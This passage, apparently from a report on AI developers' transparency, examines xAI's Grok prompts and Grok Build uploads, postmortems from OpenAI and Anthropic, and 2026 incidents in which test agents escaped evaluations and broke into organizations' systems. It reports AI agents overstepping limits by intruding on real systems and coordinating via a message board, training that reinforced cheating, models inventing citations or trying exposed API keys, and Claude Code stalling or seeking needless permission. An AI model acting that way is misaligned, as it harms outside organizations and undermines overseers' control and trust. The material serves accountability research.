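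If the three old lines had produced such replies without the published line, the test would have supported xAI's explanation. If the replies had appeared only when both were present, the published line would have been part of the cause, and xAI's apology would have omitted it. The test would still have been imperfect, because outsiders didn't know exactly how the upstream code combined a user's post with the instructions. xAI could have reduced this problem by publishing the results of its own ablations, but it gave only its conclusion in the apology.

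The New York Times experiment offers a little evidence in xAI's favor. Grok's answers moved to the right with the July 6 prompt, but The Decoder mentions no praise of Hitler in those tests. This suggests that the published line was not enough by itself to cause such praise. The evidence is weak because political survey questions are much less provocative than many posts on X.

xAI apparently did not consider the line dangerous either. The Decoder reported that xAI removed the permission to be "politically incorrect" from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but that Grok 4's prompt included it. A reader who looked only at Grok 3's file would have thought xAI had dropped the idea. According to the Times analysis, the company also restored a prompt that allowed such answers on July 15. This fits xAI's explanation that other lines were to blame, but it could also mean that xAI wanted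 politically incorrect answers enough to accept the risk.

Stopping Grok's replies was clearly right, since each new antisemitic post could have reached a large audience. Deleting the old posts spared people from seeing them, but it made xAI's timeline harder to check. If the update caused the behavior, the worst posts should all fall within the 16 hours it was active. A similar post from before the update would show that something else had contributed. xAI could have removed the posts from public view and given researchers a copy with timestamps and the messages Grok was answering.

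### How current the prompts are

The Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2025 that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts. In January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* found that xAI had last updated its published safety guidelines two months earlier. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse listed the latest commit to the repository as six months old. These dates suggest the updates stopped around November 2025.

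xAI could in principle have kept using the same prompts for those six months. This is unlikely, because *System Prompts Leaks* has separate prompts for Grok 4.2, including instructions for different personalities. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, also called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He wrote this in April, when xAI's old files were still online, so he apparently no longer counted them.

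DiResta, who had called for published prompts with a version history, wrote in May 2025 that xAI's plan might be a good step or might be "transparency theater that ends quickly". The updates seem to have lasted about six months. They were still useful, because they let the Times recreate older versions of Grok, and even the outdated files helped reporters. Ars Technica found that xAI's guidelines instructed Grok to assume good intent when users asked for images of young women. Grok publicly claimed that xAI was urgently fixing its safeguards, but no such fix had appeared in the published files.

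An outdated repository makes unannounced fixes harder to detect. While xAI kept its files current, readers could notice changes the company had not announced. Once updates stop, an unchanged file can mean that the company fixed nothing, fixed the prompt without publishing the new version, or fixed something outside the prompt. Readers would have to test the chatbot to find out, and even then, different repairs can produce the same answers.

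### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also keeps earlier versions online, including revisions between model releases. The prompt for its small model Haiku 4.5 has one version from October 2025 and another from January 2026. Willison copies these texts into a GitHub repository so readers can compare versions the same way they would with xAI's prompts.

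Such comparisons can reveal changes that a company might not advertise. Fable 5.1's prompt has a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, which Anthropic added within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. An automated summary in his repository also lists several dropped rules against encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting users to keep talking. Researchers could now test whether Fable 5.1 does this more often than Fable 5. The missing rule alone doesn't show that it does, because Anthropic may have trained the model to behave the same way without it.

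Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, also looks for product decisions in changes to the prompts, but he works from an extracted copy. The copy includes text that Anthropic leaves out of the version it publishes, though he has to trust that strangers extracted it correctly.

Anthropic's published prompts don't cover Claude Code, its coding tool, or Cowork, another of its products, and the updates don't apply to the API. OpenAI, by contrast, has made the source code of its coding tool, Codex, public, and in April 2026 Willison linked to Codex's base instructions for the model GPT-5.5. But the Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for ChatGPT, or for the main systems of Google, Meta and three Chinese developers.

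OpenAI reveals little by publishing Codex's system prompt, because the tool runs on the user's own computer and anyone can record what it sends to OpenAI's servers, including the prompt. Anthropic withholds the prompts for Claude Code, but users can record them in the same way. Publishing matters more for chatbots, because their prompts stay on the developer's servers and outsiders have to get the chatbot to reveal them.

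*Make The Prompt Public*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends that all AI companies publish their prompts and that governments consider requiring it. It expresses less concern about clumsy edits like the one in May 2025 than about subtler ones that users would not notice. It adds that a rule in any large market would effectively apply worldwide, because a prompt published in one country is public everywhere. The EU's code of practice for AI commits companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to regulators, so the public may never see the prompt.

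### Two objections to publishing prompts

Publishing a prompt can help people get around it. For example, under the guidelines that Ars Technica found, words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. Someone seeking illegal images could have learned from this which words Grok was likely to accept.

But secrecy gives little protection, since *System Prompts Leaks* contains instructions from companies that never published theirs. More than 55,000 GitHub users have starred the archive, according to Analytics Vidhya. Determined attackers can look there or extract a prompt themselves. Journalists and parents, who might have persuaded xAI to change that guideline, are less likely to do either. Companies have a better case for withholding details of filters that run outside the prompt, because a chatbot can't reveal text it never receives.

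Another objection is that prompts reveal little about a model, because much of its behavior comes from training. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's article made this point, and The Decoder complained in July 2025 that xAI still disclosed little about Grok's training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI, Google and OpenAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. In the Times experiment, xAI's prompts didn't move Grok's answers to the right on every subject, probably because its training had the opposite effect.

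Even so, prompts are worth publishing, because editing the prompt is the easiest way to push a chatbot's answers in a particular direction. A complete and current prompt would also help outsiders investigate training. If the answers changed while the prompt stayed the same, they could rule out the prompt as the cause. They can't do this with xAI's repository because they don't know whether it is complete or current.

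### Grok Build and the uploaded files

Grok Build is an xAI coding tool that users install on their computers. When they ask it to write or change software, it sends the relevant files to xAI's servers, where the model runs. In July 2026, a researcher using the name cereblab showed that it sent far more than those files. xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*, so the tool did not behave as advertised, in addition to creating a privacy problem.

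cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, recorded the tool's traffic with a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and can save what passes through. The researcher put a unique phrase in a file and instructed Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. The tool uploaded the entire project anyway, including the history of past changes. cereblab unpacked the recorded upload and found the phrase in it. The same test on a second project gave the same result.

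Another test used 12 gigabytes of random files that the model never read. The tool sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and about 5.5 gigabytes to xAI's storage, roughly 27,800 times as much, before cereblab stopped the recording. Switching off the setting "Improve the model" didn't prevent the uploads. According to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, one user reported that the tool had uploaded SSH keys (which give access to other computers), a password database and private photos.

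These recordings are unusually strong evidence because anyone with the same version could repeat them. cereblab published the commands, a fingerprint of the exact program tested, and a list of what the tests had not proved, including that xAI trained its models on the files. cereblab also withdrew an earlier conclusion that large uploads had failed. A user called wetlink confirmed that the fingerprint matched and found 339 queued uploads in the tool's logs. The uploads from one session covered the user's entire home directory. Queued uploads don't prove that the files arrived, but cereblab's recordings show the server accepting such uploads.

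xAI first stopped the uploads with a silent fix. The tool asks xAI's servers for its settings when it runs, and xAI changed the answer, so users did not have to install anything. wetlink noticed on July 13 that the servers had switched uploads off, and warned that the program could still perform them. A switch like this is the fastest way to protect users. But xAI could have turned the uploads on again just as quietly, and users would have had to keep recording the traffic to find out. wetlink therefore tested local settings too, and found one that blocked the whole-project uploads even when other settings forced them on.

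Musk then promised that all previously uploaded user data would be "completely and utterly deleted". On July 15, xAI, by then also known as SpaceXAI, released Grok Build's source code, about 845,000 lines. Willison found remnants of the upload code that xAI seemed to have disabled, including a function for uploading a session that now always returned an error. This is better than disabling uploads with a switch on xAI's servers, because anyone can see if a later version of the code removes the error.

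| What xAI or Musk said | What outsiders can check | What stays with xAI |
|---|---|---|
| The tool no longer uploads whole projects | The published code, and the traffic of each installed version | Why it uploaded them in the first place |
| The published code is Grok Build's | Whether a program compiled from it behaves like the official download | Any code xAI left out |
| It no longer keeps users' data by default | The default setting in the tool | What the servers actually store |
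| It respected users' choice to disable uploads | Recordings of the old version with particular settings | Which setting it meant |
| It deleted the data it had collected | Nothing | The files, any copies and the access records |

Publishing source code doesn't prove that users run it, because most people download a finished program from xAI. Experts could compile the code and compare the result with the download, but the two can differ for harmless reasons unless the developer has designed the process to give identical results. Recording the official program's network traffic avoids this problem because it shows what the program sends. Cautious users can compile the program themselves and run it with a model on their own computer, so that nothing has to go to xAI.

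The release also doesn't show who added the uploads, when, or why, because xAI published the code in a single commit, as it had done with its prompts. The company sends later updates from a private internal repository and doesn't accept outside contributions, according to Amplifying, a site that profiles developer tools. Willison had not seen an official explanation of why the tool uploaded everything.

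xAI's statement that it had respected the choice to disable uploads seems to contradict cereblab's test. But cereblab had switched off "Improve the model", which may govern only training, and xAI may have meant another setting. cereblab later tested the tool's new privacy option and found that it controlled how long xAI kept data, not what the tool sent. A user who saw a button labeled "privacy" would reasonably have expected more. xAI could have resolved the contradiction by naming the setting it meant.

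The deletion matters most to the people affected, but they can't check it. xAI was inconsistent in its announcement, referring to "all retained data deleted" but also saying "we are deleting all coding data that was previously retained". On July 14, cereblab noted that nobody had confirmed the deletion was complete. Amplifying later said that xAI had deleted the data, but offered no proof. Affected developers therefore have to assume that others may have seen their passwords and access keys. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) pointed out that developers might need to replace these credentials.

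An outside auditor with access to the storage system, its backups, and the records of who had opened or copied the files could have checked far more than the public could. Before deleting anything, xAI could also have published how many users and projects the uploads affected. xAI was right to delete the files quickly, because every extra day left people's secrets at risk, but a count of the files and a record of who had accessed them would not have exposed their contents. Without such records, users cannot find out whether anyone copied their files before the deletion, even if the deletion was genuine.

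## Technical postmortems

A technical postmortem should explain why a system misbehaved. OpenAI published one in April 2026 about its models' tendency to mention goblins. Anthropic published two, in September 2025 and April 2026, after users complained that Claude was giving worse answers. When xAI published the code of Grok Build, it did not explain why the tool had uploaded users' projects.

A strong postmortem contains a timeline, the scale of the problem, its cause, how the company found the cause, why its tests missed the problem, and what it will change. Outsiders can compare the timeline with their own saved conversations, but they can rarely check the scale, because only the company sees all the traffic. They can test a claim about the cause if the product or the API still lets them recreate the conditions. They have to take the company's word for why its tests missed the problem,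 and they see only the changes that reach the product. An account of how the company found the cause is useful even if nobody can repeat the work, because it shows which other explanations the company ruled out.

### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

OpenAI gave more data to explain ChatGPT's habit of talking about goblins than it had given about ChatGPT's flattery a year earlier. The goblin habit was barely a deviation from intended behavior, since OpenAI had never promised that ChatGPT would avoid the topic.

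According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

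Mentions of goblins became more frequent with GPT-5.4. In March 2026, pants2 started a discussion titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One commenter reported getting "goblin" and "gremlin" once every hour. Others guessed that the cause was a hidden watermark, engineers' slang in the training data, or a reward during training. The reward guess came closest to OpenAI's later explanation, but nobody in the thread had any way to know that.

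OpenAI looked at where ChatGPT mentioned goblins. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

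This explained the mentions of goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of all mentions appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behavior.

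It also described a loop that could have made this worse. The model wrote answers containing goblins, some of these answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learned the habit again from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap.

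OpenAI's instruction telling Codex not to talk about goblins drew much wider attention to its models' habit of mentioning them. The company had posted the instruction on GitHub with the rest of Codex's code, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* called it "weirdly emphatic". Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes an Ars Technica report that the ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. OpenAI published its explanation within days, on April 29. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* inferred that the company was responding to the attention. That seems right, since OpenAI had known about the habit for five months.

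OpenAI has good evidence that the Nerdy reward favored mentions of goblins, though it did not publish how large the advantage was. Its evidence that the habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt is weaker. Mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt, but this would also have happened if some other reward had favored creature words in every kind of answer. OpenAI could have tested this by training a small model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and counting mentions of goblins in ordinary answers. It reported no such experiment, and wrote only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

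### Outside tests of the goblin explanation

Outsiders confirmed the habit more easily than its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, found evidence of the habit in its own traffic. The post also tested five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, by sending them short prompts through the API, ten times each, with and without the Codex instructions.

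The models rarely mentioned goblins. When asked without a system prompt for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Goblins appeared twice in 100 answers to an open question about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 was the exception, naming "goblin" as its favorite word that starts with G and ends with N in eight out of ten tries. The author took these results as evidence against training as the cause and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes prompt the models to mention goblins.

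OpenAI's data suggest the opposite, and the test could easily have missed what OpenAI found. The habit appeared in metaphors, and a one-word answer leaves little room for those. Ten tries are also too few to reliably detect a rare habit. If one answer in 50 mentioned a goblin, ten answers would contain none 82% of the time. The author called the study "surface-level". Nobody outside OpenAI would have known to try the Nerdy prompt without the company's figures.

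OpenAI made a better test possible by publishing most of that prompt. Someone could give it to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 through the API, ask each model for a few thousand ordinary explanations, and count how often creatures are mentioned. If the mentions increased from one model to the next, the prompt alone could not be the cause. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin ban, so any Codex user can check whether the ban works. Neither test would identify the reward, which existed only in OpenAI's training.

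Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether habits spread in the way OpenAI described. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "goblin", under one of 15 system prompts, and then counted how often the word appeared under the other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the models used the word widely under other prompts. After training under some of the other prompts, the habit stayed confined to the training prompt.

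The researchers also trained the models on three other behaviors, including sycophancy. They measured how much each training prompt shifted the model's internal activity away from its default state. The larger the shift, the more the new behavior was confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

A habit learned under one prompt can therefore spread, as OpenAI claimed, but it doesn't always. A strong personality such as Nerdy might even keep it from spreading, which would fit with goblins remaining far more common in Nerdy answers. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model that had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt later mentioned them almost equally often under different prompts. This is consistent with OpenAI's loop, if goblins entered the general fine-tuning data. But the researchers trained small models to imitate answers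 full of goblins, whereas OpenAI rewarded a much larger model for metaphors with creatures, so the study shows what can happen in training but doesn't establish what happened at OpenAI.

### Claude's worse answers in August 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic at first found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude.

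From August 5, Anthropic sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the servers shared work made it more common. It peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

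The fault could affect 30% of users but only 0.8% of requests because heavy users make many requests. Even at 0.8%, someone who made 50 independent requests would have had a one-in-three chance of hitting the fault at least once. The requests weren't independent, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints confusing.

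A faulty setting introduced on August 25 caused more visible problems. Claude occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. To write text, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and randomly picks one of the more likely ones. The model is too large for one chip, so several chips have to compare results to find the most likely tokens. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, which under certain conditions returned completely wrong results and could exclude the most likely token.

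Anthropic had accidentally hidden this fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a different problem, in which calculations at different levels of numerical precision gave different answers about which token was most likely. When engineers fixed that problem in late August and removed the workaround, they exposed the fault in the approximate method. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in the small model Haiku 3.5. The company could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

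Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. The policy is a good one, but this drawback makes users' own reports more valuable.

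Outsiders could not check the 0.8% or 16% figures, but they could check several of the other claims with records they already had. Developers who had saved Claude's answers could search those from August 25 to September 2 for stray Thai characters. According to Anthropic, this fault did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, so finding the same characters in their saved answers would have contradicted the postmortem. Anthropic also showed the short program it had used to reproduce the compiler fault and gave it to the compiler's engineers. An expert with a TPU and the old compiler could run that program to confirm the fault, but not to learn how many of Claude's answers it had spoiled.

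Anthropic also kept users informed once it was investigating. On September 12, *Model output quality* (2025), a post on its status page, announced that the company had identified the causes and would publish a postmortem the following week, which it did. Willison (2025) was "really glad" to see so much detail.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, users of Claude Code complained again. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo found that cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

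Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied to what appears to be the same analysis. He named two changes that could have reduced how much Claude thought before acting. On February 9, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how long it thinks, and on March 3 it had lowered the default effort to medium. He defended both changes and explained how to undo them. His reply was specific and useful, but he treated the decline as a matter of settings. One user responded that he had learned of the new default only after the quality "nosedived" and he had lost perhaps a day of work.

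On April 23, the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a change to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
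- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic removed it on April 20, after an ablation had shown a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The bug got past code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic's employees often used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when they tested public builds. When the company later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

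Outsiders could test this explanation much better than the one from 2025 because Claude Code runs on users' computers. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request carried an instruction to discard all but the latest reasoning. Anyone with a version from before the fix could leave a session idle for an hour, resume it while recording the program's traffic, as cereblab did with Grok Build, and look for that instruction on every turn. Repeating the test on the repaired version would show whether the fix worked.

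Testing the system prompt line would be more expensive. Anthropic published its wording, so a tester could run coding tasks through the API with and without it. But if the 3% drop means success fell from 60% to 57%, the tester would need about 4,200 independent attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic also wrote that the line was harmful in combination with other prompt changes, so a tester would also need the rest of the prompt.

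The published outside measurements are mostly inconclusive. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That is hardly a decline, and the comparison is between two models rather than Claude Code before and after a change. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but without his tasks and dates nobody can match the drop to any of Anthropic's three changes.

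### The three accounts side by side

| Part | OpenAI on goblins | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Mostly months and model versions | Dates for each fault and fix | Dates for each change and fix, with version numbers for the later fixes |
| Scale | Relative increases, and the share of goblins from Nerdy answers | Shares of requests and users for the routing fault only | No share of users; a 3% drop on one evaluation |
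| Cause | A reward for the Nerdy style, which spread | Misrouted requests, a faulty setting, a compiler fault | Lower default effort, a caching bug, a line in the system prompt |
| How the company established it | Compared rewards and tracked mentions during training | Reproduced the compiler fault; few details on the others | Ablations for the prompt line; few details on the bug |
| Why tests missed it | The habit crept in without a failed test | Noisy tests, and mistakes that Claude recovered from | Employees used other builds, and the tests were too narrow |
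| Changes | Removed the reward, filtered data, built audit tools | More sensitive tests, running continuously on live systems | More employees on the public build, broad tests for every prompt change |
| Complaints before confirmation | Counted the words and saw little cause for alarm | Saw normal variation for weeks, then opened a public incident | Saw normal variation, then pointed users to settings |

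Both companies received accurate complaints and took weeks or months to act on them. The delay is partly understandable, because users of a system with random outputs will always report that it has become worse. OpenAI's early count was the better reaction, because it turned a vague complaint into a number the company could compare across models. But OpenAI did not explain the goblins publicly until outsiders had found the ban.

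Users reacted worse to Anthropic's response in 2026 than in 2025. Nolan reports that many felt "gaslit", because the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Their anger is understandable, because users who raised the effort setting, as Cherny suggested, would still have run into the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

### A company still chooses what to include

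A detailed postmortem can mislead as well as a vague one, because the company selects the facts and readers tend to trust precise numbers. Anthropic's April postmortem gives some reason for this worry. According to the analysis that Cherny answered, Claude's thinking had already fallen by about 67% in late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed. Cherny suspected that a change in how Claude Code displayed thinking had distorted the measurement, but he also said that adaptive thinking would have had an effect. Anthropic told Nolan that it had documented the causes "in full", yet the postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. Anthropic may have ruled it out, but readers can't tell why it was omitted.

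Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, but in both postmortems it denied degrading its models on purpose. In April, it also wrote that its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort before it made that setting the default. The denial is true only in the sense that the model itself stayed the same. Anthropic gave delays and users' limits as its reasons for the change, but shorter thinking also saves computing power. Only internal planning documents could show how much the savings mattered.

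The best reply to the worry about selection is that other people can contradict specific claims. The gap in February is visible only because Anthropic published the date of each change. Its 2025 postmortem also has a small inconsistency, dating the change that exposed the compiler fault to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another. Microsoft's mention of a "vulnerability" in Tay is too vague to check in this way. A former employee, a court or a customer with good logs can compare details like Anthropic's dates with other evidence years later.

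In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. In April 2026, it wrote that its evaluations had again failed to reproduce the problems users reported. Anthropic may have kept its promise by monitoring its models, but the faults were in Claude Code, and users who read the first postmortem would have expected the new evaluations to catch them. Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

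This reply has limits. Outsiders can contradict a postmortem only if they have evidence of their own, and in the goblin case only the developer has the rewards and the training data. Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements. Readers noticed the missing explanation for February only because a customer had kept thousands of session records and an employee had answered her in public.

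### Are companies more open about harmless quirks?

OpenAI's goblin problem was funny, and the company's explanation included percentages, a prompt and a joke command. xAI's explanation of Grok's remarks about "white genocide" did not even include the wording of the instruction behind them. These cases might suggest that companies explain failures in detail only when the details can't hurt them.

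OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's flattery is the fairest comparison, because the company blamed a reward signal for both the flattery and the goblins. It reported how often the reward favored the unwanted words in the goblin case, but never published the equivalent figure for thumbs-up clicks in the flattery case. Legal risk may be one reason, since the flattery may have harmed vulnerable people and such a figure could matter in court, while a lawsuit over the goblins is unlikely. But OpenAI also had months to study the goblins and wrote about the flattery within days, and words are much easier to count than flattery.

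Other cases don't fit the pattern well. Anthropic lost money and customers because of its faults, yet it described them in detail, down to the numerical precision its chips used. After Grok praised Hitler, a very embarrassing failure, xAI named three lines that its ablations had identified. In September 2026, OpenAI began to publish reports of misaligned behavior, including behavior it had not yet explained or fixed. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports, in which models invented a citation and tried to use an exposed API key, among other things. These failures are less charming than the goblin case, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish and was not responding to a journalist.

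These are far too few cases to support a general rule. Most of the detailed accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic and the thinnest from xAI, so a difference between companies could easily look like a difference between harmless and costly failures. The kind of cost may also matter. A thorough explanation might persuade Anthropic's paying customers not to leave for a competitor, whereas lawyers for a company facing a regulator or a lawsuit will usually advise it to write less.

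## Four companies after their test agents entered outside systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had to explain incidents in which AI agents they were testing had entered real organizations' systems without permission. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer.) Because these failures were so similar, the companies' responses can be compared more fairly than responses to goblins and antisemitic posts. One difference is that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that should not have been open.

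### Who revealed the break-ins

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had carried out the attack. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and it announced the connection the next day.

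OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. A week after starting the search, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organizations during tests involving Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement on August 5. Google confirmed in September, after a newspaper report, that its agents had done something similar. Little else is clear about Meta and Google, so the comparison with them is rough.

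| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who revealed it | Hugging Face revealed the attack, OpenAI its own role | Anthropic | Meta made a statement on August 5 | A newspaper, then Google |
| Delay | 10 days from the first break-in to OpenAI's statement | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases, eight for the fourth | Not known | Not known |
| Cause given | Cheating reinforced in training, unusually persistent agents, missing safeguards | An open internet connection; later also biased reasoning and recklessness | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Not known |
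| Material released | A technical report, and excerpts from agents' messages and reasoning | One transcript | None known | None known |
| Who else saw evidence | METR, Redwood Research and CrowdStrike; Hugging Face had its own logs | Irregular; METR, under an agreement announced in September | Presumably Irregular | Not known |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true but flattering, because the alert came on July 19, eight days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

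Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, including a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. In late July, four weeks before OpenAI's full report, it published a postmortem with lines of code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face reported that it had cut the attackers off on July 13, and outside investigators later found the same date in OpenAI's records.

Anthropic's disclosure depended much more on its own honesty. The two organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, so the public might never have learned of them if Anthropic had kept quiet. However, Anthropic started looking for intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

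TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* claims that automated detection has found no agent breakouts at either company. This is too harsh on OpenAI, whose investigation began with an alert from a monitoring tool. But that alert was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and it came after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems.

### What METR and Redwood saw at OpenAI

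OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' conduct while it was still doing its own investigation. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between July 29 and August 16. They published a joint report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI did not pay for the work but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the data.

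The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and full written reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board that about 1,200 agents had used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers and spoke to nine of them in some depth.

They also checked whether OpenAI had given them a fair sample. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts (some duplicates), chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to match each one to an agent in their transcripts. They concluded that these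 agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not hold back the worst transcripts, because it would also have had to delete those agents' messages from the board.

The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was sensible, but it meant no outsider could reproduce the behavior. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from the company.

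OpenAI's terms excluded many of the questions that matter most for preventing another attack:

- how training had produced the behavior
- whether it belonged to a broader pattern, though outsiders soon found posts apparently left by OpenAI agents on a German wiki
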